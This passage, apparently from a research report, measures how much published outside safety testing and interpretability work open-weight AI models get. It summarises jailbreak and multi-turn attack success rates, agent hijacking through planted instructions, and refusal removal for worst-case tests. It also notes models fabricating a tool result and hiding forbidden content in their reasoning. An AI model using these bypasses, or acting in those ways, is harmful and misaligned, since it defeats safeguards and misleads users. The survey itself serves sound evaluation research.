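### Apertus, rival laboratories and leaderboards

The Apertus team, led by two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre, gave outside testers more access. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, it let three organisations test near-final versions, along with copies whose safeguards the team had removed. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested hacking ability, Spiez Laboratory covered chemical, biological and similar weapons, and the Cyber-Defence Campus looked at overall risk. The last two belong to the Swiss defence department. Orange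 Cyberdefense found the models of limited use to an attacker and well behind other common open-weight models.

People outside the project carried out this lighter form of worst-case testing, and few open-weight releases have had as much. But the public can read Orange's findings only in the developers' summary. The developers provide their full review on request and keep the criteria for their own manual tests private, since these could help someone with bad intentions.

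A month before release, about 50 engineers and experts from another 15 organisations checked whether the models were ready to deploy. They found faults, including one that let the larger model invent the result of a tool it had called. The test involved many outsiders, but its purpose was to get the models working on other people's systems, not to look for dangerous capabilities.

Some outside tests come from rival laboratories, which may have an interest in the results. To judge whether gpt-oss would add to existing risks, OpenAI ran biology tests on R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It did not retrain these models as it had retrained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the tests therefore underestimated the rivals' worst case. This did not favour OpenAI, since it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, but it means the results give only a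 lower bound on the worst that Kimi K2 can do. Self-interest is a bigger worry when a company that sells closed models reports on an open competitor alone, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. It seems better to count such tests and state the tester's interest than to discard them, since other laboratories can repeat them.

A leaderboard can be independent of the developer and still involve almost no scrutiny. Software runs each model on fixed questions and posts the score, perhaps without anyone reading the answers. If a hub ran a hazardous-knowledge quiz on every upload, nominal coverage would approach 100 per cent within weeks. The scores would help somewhat in choosing which models to examine properly. But Xu and colleagues, who use one such quiz, WMDP, do not treat a lower score as better, because the results partly reflect general ability.

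### Who tests for which harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of developers' and outsiders' testing, and it covers social harms rather than weapons or hacking. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties, 13 from developers, and 18 from a mix of the two. The researchers scored the reporting from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial cost, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. They also interviewed developers in September 2025.

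Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62, but these scores measure how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the test. Some of the gap probably comes from the method. A developer's report that omits bias scores zero for it, whereas a search for outside studies of bias finds only studies that evaluate it. The findings about which subjects each group covers are probably more reliable than the size of the gap. Outsiders provided the most thorough work on bias, sensitive content and uneven performance. Developers covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject, which an interviewee attributed to companies' fear for their reputations.

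Developers' reporting has become less thorough in some areas. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reporting on bias also declined, though less steadily. Meta scored 3 on bias for its Llama 1 and Llama 2 models and no more than 1 for any later Llama, though it still scored 3 on environmental cost for Llama 4. One developer told the interviewers that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay".

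Outsiders can't fill all of these gaps. Only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the training cost, what machines it ran on and who did the labelling and moderation. Only 12 per cent of developers' reports covered that labour, and third parties barely covered it. The same limit applies to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says it roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss, and nobody could have confirmed this from the weights.

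Outside evaluators also focus on popular models. The most-evaluated models were GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, followed by several generations of Qwen. Reuel and colleagues excluded community-made variants, so their figures do not show how much testing those receive.

### A minimum for counting

A reasonable minimum for estimating coverage is a published test of at least one dangerous capability or safeguard, run on an identified set of weights by people unaffiliated with the developer. RAND uses its own criteria to count safety tests.

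"Published" means other people can read the result. "Unaffiliated" means the developer neither employed nor directed the testers and had no veto over what they published, so competitors qualify. The weights must be identifiable because a family name like "Qwen" covers many models and because pre-release tests often use a slightly different version from the final one, as happened with gpt-oss and Apertus 1.5.

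AISI's cybersecurity tests of GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's biology tests of R1-0528 meet this standard. METR's review of gpt-oss and the commissioned tests by SecureBio and Orange do not.

The best argument for a looser rule is that the minimum excludes commissioned testing done before release. Gpt-oss and Apertus 1.5 had more careful outside examination before release than most open-weight models, but neither meets the minimum until someone unaffiliated publishes a test of it. Commissioned testing is also the most able to prevent harm, because it can happen before the weights are public, when the developer can still hold them back.

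The case for a stricter rule is that the minimum allows shallow testing. A single set of refusal prompts is enough to meet it, yet gpt-oss went from a score of zero to better than experts once OpenAI had trained the refusals away. Someone mainly worried about deliberate misuse could reasonably accept only worst-case testing. But few outsiders can afford to do that in full, so the count might be close to zero for almost every group of models, and readers would learn little from it about which groups get attention.

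The minimum therefore requires strict independence but little depth. Commissioned tests need a separate count so that well-examined models don't appear untested. Requiring little depth is useful because, if few models meet even this minimum, the share with unaffiliated worst-case testing must be smaller still.

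## How much safety testing the leading models receive

At least ten of twelve best-known open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026 have had the minimum of an outside test of a dangerous capability or a safeguard. None appears to have had a worst-case test from anyone unaffiliated with its developer. Coverage is much lower beyond the best-known models, at perhaps a quarter of the major families.

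### RAND's review of evaluation practice

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 open-weight model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that evaluators mostly follow practices meant for closed models, which don't account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose four approaches for making evaluation proportional to those risks. Only one family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

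RAND reviewed evaluation practice rather than counting outside tests, and the results can differ a good deal. OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss was well suited to an open release, but OpenAI did it in-house. A set of refusal prompts run by an outsider counts as independent scrutiny but doesn't address the particular risks of open weights. To find out how many of the 37 families outsiders have tested, we need to go through the testers.

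### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published five reports, one jointly with AISI, that measured the hacking ability of eight open-weight models.

The earliest report tested the capabilities and safeguards of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, and compared them with American models, including gpt-oss. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more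 likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on leading American models.

The next two reports were narrower. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software, science and mathematics, and measured how far its answers followed Chinese Communist Party positions. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the model scored 40.0, below gpt-oss at 49.5 and GPT-5 at 73.5. In May 2026, CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, covering only capabilities. DeepSeek had reported that the model was level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and some of them weren't public, so DeepSeek had less opportunity to prepare for them.

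GLM-5.2 was tested most thoroughly. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on their own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. An automated system that kept devising new attacks needed more attempts to hijack it than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than to hijack the closed American ones. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

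CAISI tested GLM-5.2 broadly but left the model's trained refusals in place, so this wasn't a worst-case test. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### The British comparison on hacking

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because it thought each might be the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. On the 70 short tasks, V4-Pro was five months behind the closed models and GLM-5.2 was four months behind.

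AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out.

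AISI concludes that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The short tasks are stronger evidence than the cyber ranges because there are only a few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the real gap is probably a little smaller.

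The open-weight models also cost less to run. One full attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could make one attempt with Opus or about 70 with V4-Pro, which partly makes up for its lower chance of success on each attempt.

CAISI and AISI both place GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. They used different tasks, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

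In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot had published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives it 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points between reports probably mean little.

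After that, the security company Irregular tested a copy of Kimi K3 that it hosted itself. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests, from short exercises to a search for unknown flaws in real software. The model did well on the short exercises and was especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

The choice of models partly reflects government policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI tested gpt-oss only for comparison. An open-weight model from an American company is therefore less likely to get its own government test. When the DeepSeek results came out, the US Commerce Secretary cited them as proof that "American AI dominates", but the measurements are still useful.

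### Non-profits, companies and rival developers

SaferAI, a non-profit, compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on hacking and biology and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it.

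This seems to contradict CAISI, which found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. Those requests were 30 single questions that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten practical tasks that involved building an attack, without an openly malicious purpose, it refused none. A tester would have called the safeguards fairly good after using only the questions, or useless after using only the practical tasks, which is a good reason to want more than one outside test of an important model.

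Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has results from a research institute and a competitor. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, ranks it first among open-weight models on its index of hacking ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry rates it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in September 2026, so those closed models date from February or March, just before Anthropic's April release of Mythos Preview, which showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

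Anthropic's assessment is more alarming. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that the company also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak and easy to get past. An index averages over many tasks, so a model could match Mythos on some and still rank below it overall. Because Anthropic is a competitor, Epoch's figure is a safer estimate of the gap, though it doesn't measure safeguards.

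Moonshot tried to reduce the risk in its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking data before it published the weights in October, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, examined the model soon afterwards. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4 per cent when the requests used a simple bypass. That result measures the model's willingness to help. Testing Moonshot's claim that it cut the model's hacking skills would require measuring those skills, as was done for Kimi K3.

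Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, compared three open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra) with Claude Opus 4.8. It believes this was the first public study of their safety properties and writes that independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist". CAISI and AISI had already tested V4 Pro, but mainly for capabilities. Ubicloud found that Opus 4.8 withstood automated attacks much better than the open-weight models. The open-weight models sometimes gave harmless final answers but included the forbidden material in their visible reasoning. A benchmark that grades only the final answer would miss this.

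Chinese organisations also test open-weight models, often many at a time. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones of increasing risk. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it called for more detailed work to reach firmer conclusions.

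Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, monitors model families over time. Its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that hacking, biological and chemical risks rose and then fell over a year for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, while biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. Models that reason at length before answering were much more capable than others but hardly any safer. This monitoring covers developers that the American and British institutes have not, but a family's trend is less useful to someone deciding whether to run a particular model.

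### One test across many models

Results from different testers are hard to compare because each uses its own questions. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by running the same attacks on eight open-weight models from eight developers. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and they used one of those products for the tests. The paper also recommends buying products of this kind, so Cisco had some interest in finding weaknesses.

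In the single-turn part, the testers sent each model 1,024 harmful or manipulative prompts, one at a time. In the multi-turn part, an attacking model held a conversation with the target, for example by starting with innocent questions and gradually asking for more. Another model judged whether each attack succeeded. Each multiple in the last column below is the ratio of the paper's two success rates.

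| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

Attack success rates averaged 13.1 per cent for single prompts and 64.2 per cent for conversations. The paper describes conversations as two to ten times as effective, but its own figures show a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. The models' safety ranking also changes with the method. Qwen3-32B looks slightly safer than Gemma 3 1B when tested with single prompts, but in conversations it is among the worst of the eight models and Gemma is the best.

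Chang and colleagues attribute the differences partly to developers' priorities, since Google and OpenAI write more about safety in their technical reports than Alibaba or Mistral. That may be right, but eight models are too few to establish it. Gemma 3 1B also has only about a billion parameters, and may sometimes have failed to produce anything the judge would count as harmful. The paper warns of false positives and false negatives because models both carried out and judged the attacks. The large gap between single prompts and conversations is probably still real, since it appears for all eight models.

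Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a newer project, aims to do this kind of comparison continuously. It had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks by early December 2026. Gray Swan, which also sells AI security products, keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It has tested 54 models, open and closed, on how well their safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst.

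Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models. In the one held in November 2026, attempts succeeded 11.4 per cent of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the weakest model, and 0.3 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the strongest. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.114)^{20} \approx 91\%$$

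for the Nemotron model and about 6 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but the calculation shows why even a low rate per attempt can offer little protection.

The tracker could greatly improve testing coverage, since Gray Swan intends to test each new frontier release and publish every result. However, the tracker's four newest reports are all on closed models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

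### Coverage of twelve major releases

The table below covers four kinds of outside test for twelve prominent releases. It includes only tests described so far that name a particular model or its immediate update, so it omits Concordia AI's results for whole model families. It also omits Gray Swan's tracker, because its totals combine open and closed models. METR is left out because its best-known measurements, of how long a task a model can complete, concern general ability rather than a specific danger. A dash means that none of the tests described here fits, though someone else may have published one.

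| Release | Hacking ability | Biological ability | Refusals and attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | CAISI | Wallace and colleagues (R1-0528 update) | NIST | – |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | – | – | Chang and colleagues (smallest chat model only) | – |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | – | Wallace and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | – |
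| gpt-oss, August 2025 | CAISI | commissioned only | Chang and colleagues | commissioned only |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | CAISI | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, AISI | – | Ubicloud | – |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, AISI, SaferAI | SaferAI | CAISI, SaferAI | – |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, Irregular | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | – | – | – | – |
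| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Epoch AI, Anthropic | – | Anthropic | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | – | – | FAR.AI | – |

Ten of the twelve models (83 per cent) meet the minimum. Gpt-oss is one of them because CAISI and Cisco tested it without a commission from OpenAI. Six models (50 per cent) meet a stricter standard of at least one test of a dangerous capability and one of safeguards. None appears to have received worst-case testing from an unaffiliated tester.

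Seven releases were tested on hacking, but only three on biology. OpenAI did two of the three biology tests.

Tests that alter a model are especially hard to run on many models because fine-tuning takes so much computing, as Casper and colleagues point out. This helps explain why the worst-case column is empty. However, the government institutes have the staff and machines for at least the lighter form of these tests, which only removes refusals, so the computing required probably isn't the only reason.

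The 83 per cent depends heavily on which models are in the table. Replacing two tested models with untested ones would lower coverage to 67 per cent. The selection also favours Chinese developers that the institutes follow closely. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai account for seven of the twelve releases, and all seven have at least one test, compared with three of the other five. But if Gray Swan has tested Llama 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, coverage at the minimum depth is 100 per cent.

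RAND's 37 families allow a broader estimate. The tests described here cover eight families from its period: DeepSeek R1, V3.1 and V4, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss. If all eight are among RAND's 37, coverage is about 22 per cent. Adding MiniMax and Hunyuan, based on Concordia AI's monitoring, raises it to 27 per cent. This is a low estimate, since a full search of university papers would surely find more. Still, the contrast with 83 per cent suggests outside testers concentrate on perhaps a dozen famous models and seldom test the rest.

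### Closed models of the same period

The open-weight GLM-5.2 and the closed GPT-5.5 have had almost the same public testing. CAISI, AISI and SaferAI each tested both, because evaluators usually judge an open-weight model by comparing it with the best closed ones. CAISI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 for hacking ability and safeguards, and Ubicloud used it as a baseline. The best open-weight models are not neglected if judged only by the number of published outside tests.

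The closed models have had more scrutiny before release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their hacking abilities. The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, but they could run only the tests that Moonshot's hosting allowed.

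Developers of closed models can also give testers special versions. CAISI ran its capability tests on copies of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their usual external filters. This made them roughly comparable to downloaded weights, which come without such filters. CAISI left the models' own refusals in place, so the closed models did not get a full worst-case test either.

When FAR.AI launched its leaderboard of safeguards in July 2026, it ranked four models, all closed. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that finding one with their tools would cost an attacker more than $14,000. They found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, so closed models can also have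 very weak safeguards.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for independent evaluators will produce meaningful oversight. For open-weight models, such arrangements matter only for tests before release.

### Tests that stay unpublished

These figures count only published tests. Governments and companies also test models privately, so real coverage may be much higher. AISI, the clearest example, tested open-weight models for much of 2025 but didn't publish its first analysis of them until mid-2026, and then gave the earlier results only as a single range of six to ten months. A count of public tests at the end of 2025 would have missed all of that work.

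The United States may be doing more safety testing than the public can see. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models with a classified annex, which might draw on such tests. The public part warns that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

The main American review programme probably adds little to the testing of open-weight models, though. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this voluntary programme apparently excludes both Chinese and American ones. This is hard to confirm because the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). If MacCarthy is right, the programme widens the gap in testing between closed and open-weight models.

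Unpublished government tests probably cover many of the same models as the public ones. AISI picks open-weight models that might be the best at hacking, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also concentrates on the most advanced models. More such tests would add to what is known about DeepSeek or Kimi but would add little about the less famous of RAND's 37 model families. Companies' private tests may cover a wider range of models, since a bank or hospital would test whatever model it planned to use.

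Whether to count unpublished tests depends on the purpose of measuring coverage. A government can use a secret test to warn power station operators or put pressure on a developer, but a hospital can't use it to choose between two models, and other laboratories can't check it for mistakes. Public coverage is therefore the right measure of what users and researchers can know about a model, but it understates what governments know, perhaps by a lot for the few models they worry about most.

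## How much interpretability research each model receives

Interpretability researchers concentrate on small models from a few developers. Google and Alibaba made 30 of the 40 models in one major public catalogue of interpretability tools. The catalogue includes versions of only three of the twelve prominent releases in the coverage table above: Gemma 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Outsiders have tested all seven releases from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but only one of them, DeepSeek R1, appears to have a public interpretability tool of the most common kind. That tool covers a single layer.

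### Why each model needs its own tools

As Larch processes a sentence, each of its layers, or successive stages of computation, produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers call these numbers activations. A single activation rarely stands for anything recognisable, because the model mixes many concepts in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to unmix them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it in two steps:

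$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $f(x)$ is a much longer list of features. The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero, so only a few stay active, and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from those few. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

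The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $x$. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. If training works, many features correspond to something a person can name. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a feature that is active on idioms, such as "raining cats and dogs".

To build a full set of SAEs for a model, researchers run a large amount of text through it, record the activations at one layer and train an SAE on them. They repeat this for every layer, and McDougall and colleagues did it at three places within each layer. They then have to find out what the features mean, often by showing another AI model the passages where a feature is active and asking for a description. To test the description, they can strengthen or suppress the feature and check that the output changes accordingly.

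An SAE made for one model generally won't work on a separately trained model. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in one layer of one model, and the second model will probably represent the same concept in a different direction. Often the layers also differ in size, so the matrices don't fit. According to *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes Alibaba's own tools for its models, each layer of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 activations per token, while Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048.

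Interpretability tools can be larger than the model they are used to study. Alibaba's sparse autoencoders for Qwen3-8B have 65,536 features per layer, so the two matrices for each layer hold about 537 million parameters. Over 36 layers, that is about 19 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model has. Alibaba made two such sets.

Google DeepMind has published some figures for the computing and storage used to make its Gemma Scope releases. The first Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. Making it took about 15 per cent as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of storage for the successor, roughly five times as much.

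In money, the computing for the first suite would come to roughly $110,000. This estimate assumes that training takes six operations per weight per token and that Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens:

$$0.15 \times 6 \times (9 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

A rented chip that does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need 45,000 hours, which at perhaps $2.50 an hour comes to about $112,500. Storage could cost more, since 20 pebibytes at $20 a terabyte per month comes to about $450,000 a month. Neither figure includes salaries.

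Training an SAE for just one layer is far cheaper than training a full set. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* was trained on 200 million tokens. Running a model of that size over that much text takes about an hour on the same chip, so the computing probably cost tens of dollars at most. Cost therefore explains why few models have a full set of SAEs, but not why a small model would have none.

### How long models wait

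The first Gemma Scope tools came out on 31 July 2024, when *Making LLMs Explainable* described Gemma 2 2B as "newly released", so Google had evidently built them before releasing the model. The tools for Gemma 3 came out nine months after the model, and even then they weren't quite ready to browse. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that they were still uploading feature descriptions for some of the Gemma 3 models and expected to finish in mid-February.

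Qwen (2026) announced Alibaba's suite on 30 April 2026. It covers three Qwen3 models, then a year old, and four newer Qwen3.5 models. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, made the Llama Scope suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The interpretability company Goodfire has published SAEs for single layers of several larger models. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) dates two of them to 10 January 2025. For DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b, the table uses the date of Goodfire's last update, so the first upload may have been earlier.

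| Model | Model released | SAEs made by | Layers | SAEs available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | Google DeepMind | all | July 2024 | none |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | Google DeepMind | all | July 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | OpenMOSS | all | October 2024 | 3 months |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | Goodfire | one | January 2025 | 5 weeks |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Goodfire | one | April 2025 | 3 months |
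| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Google DeepMind | all | December 2025 | 9 months |
| Qwen3 (three models) | April 2025 | Qwen | all | April 2026 | 12 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | Goodfire | one | August 2025 | 3 days |
| Qwen3.5 (four models) | February–March 2026 | Qwen | all | April 2026 | 2 months |

The waits depend less on technical difficulty than on whether someone has decided to do the work. Goodfire had an SAE for gpt-oss-20b within three days of the model's release, and the SAE's name suggests it came from a hackathon. The table understates the waits because it leaves out every model for which this work has not yet been done.

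Most of the full suites come from the models' developers, so they aren't independent scrutiny, though they make it much easier for outsiders to study the models. Outsiders would struggle to reproduce the suites exactly, because Alibaba trained its SAEs on private training data and Google used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data.

Relying on developers is risky because their priorities change. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team wrote that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it still hoped the suite would be useful. For the next generation, Gemma 4, the public SAEs come from one researcher, David Chanin. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for sharing interpretability tools, also credits him with SAEs for Qwen3.5, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 3 7B, a model from the research institute Ai2.

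Newer methods may shorten the wait. *ICA Lens* uses a standard statistical technique to find meaningful directions in a model's activations without training another dictionary of features. HeadVis displays a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. It covered 37 models by June 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, probably helped by the fact that attention heads are already part of each model. McDougall and colleagues describe SAE suites as costly compared with probes or steering vectors, which look for one chosen concept at a time. A model with no SAEs may therefore still have had some interpretability research, though researchers using probes or steering vectors have to know what they are looking for.

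### Which models researchers study

Neuronpedia's catalogue, the source of the 40 models above, is the best available evidence of how interpretability researchers divide their attention among models. In autumn 2026 it had 18 models from Google, 12 from Alibaba, three each from Meta and OpenAI, two from Ai2, and one each from DeepSeek and the research group EleutherAI. It had none from Moonshot, Z.ai or Mistral. Even if all 40 were among the roughly 1,500 mainline models that Lambert and Brand follow, they would make up less than 3 per cent of that group. A listed model may still have received little study. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is in the catalogue but does not appear in any release title there.

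The models are also small. Twenty-six of the 40 have fewer than 10 billion weights, and all but two have 32 billion or fewer. Most university laboratories cannot study the largest models, which need many chips just to run.

The results are slightly different if we count projects instead of models. Of the 35 projects in the catalogue, 18 have a language model's name in the title. Qwen and Llama appear in four titles each, Gemma and GPT-2 in three each, Olmo in two, and gpt-oss and EleutherAI's Pythia in one each. This is a small sample from one website, and a project can include anything from one SAE to hundreds. Still, GPT-2 dates from 2019 and appears as often as Gemma, which suggests that researchers don't choose models by how dangerous they might be. A small, familiar model is a sensible choice for testing a new method.

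Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 papers on AI in general, from December 2022 to 24 August 2026, and found Llama in 5,649. In the last, partial quarter, 1.92 per cent of papers mentioned Llama and 1.30 per cent mentioned Qwen. Yet Qwen has about 2.6 times as many variants on Hugging Face as Meta's models do, so researchers seem to have been slower than other developers to switch from Llama to Qwen. A mention doesn't prove that the researchers used the model or studied its internals.

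In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named each of eight popular open-weight model families. The 557 papers they reviewed date from 2019 to 2024. In 258 of them, researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. Of those 258 papers, 67 per cent involved fine-tuning a model and 27 per cent involved examining its internals.

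About 70 of the papers reviewed, or one in eight, are on internals. Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-2 account for 223 of the 258 papers (86 per cent), and the true concentration is probably higher because the study capped each family at 100 papers. The study also favours older models, because recent papers have had less time to collect citations.

### Research that uses a model without scrutinising it

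AI researchers now routinely use open-weight models. At the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to a fall study by Hugging Face reported by 凤凰网. Most of these papers were probably about something other than the models themselves, so the ratio is weak evidence that open-weight models get plenty of scrutiny.

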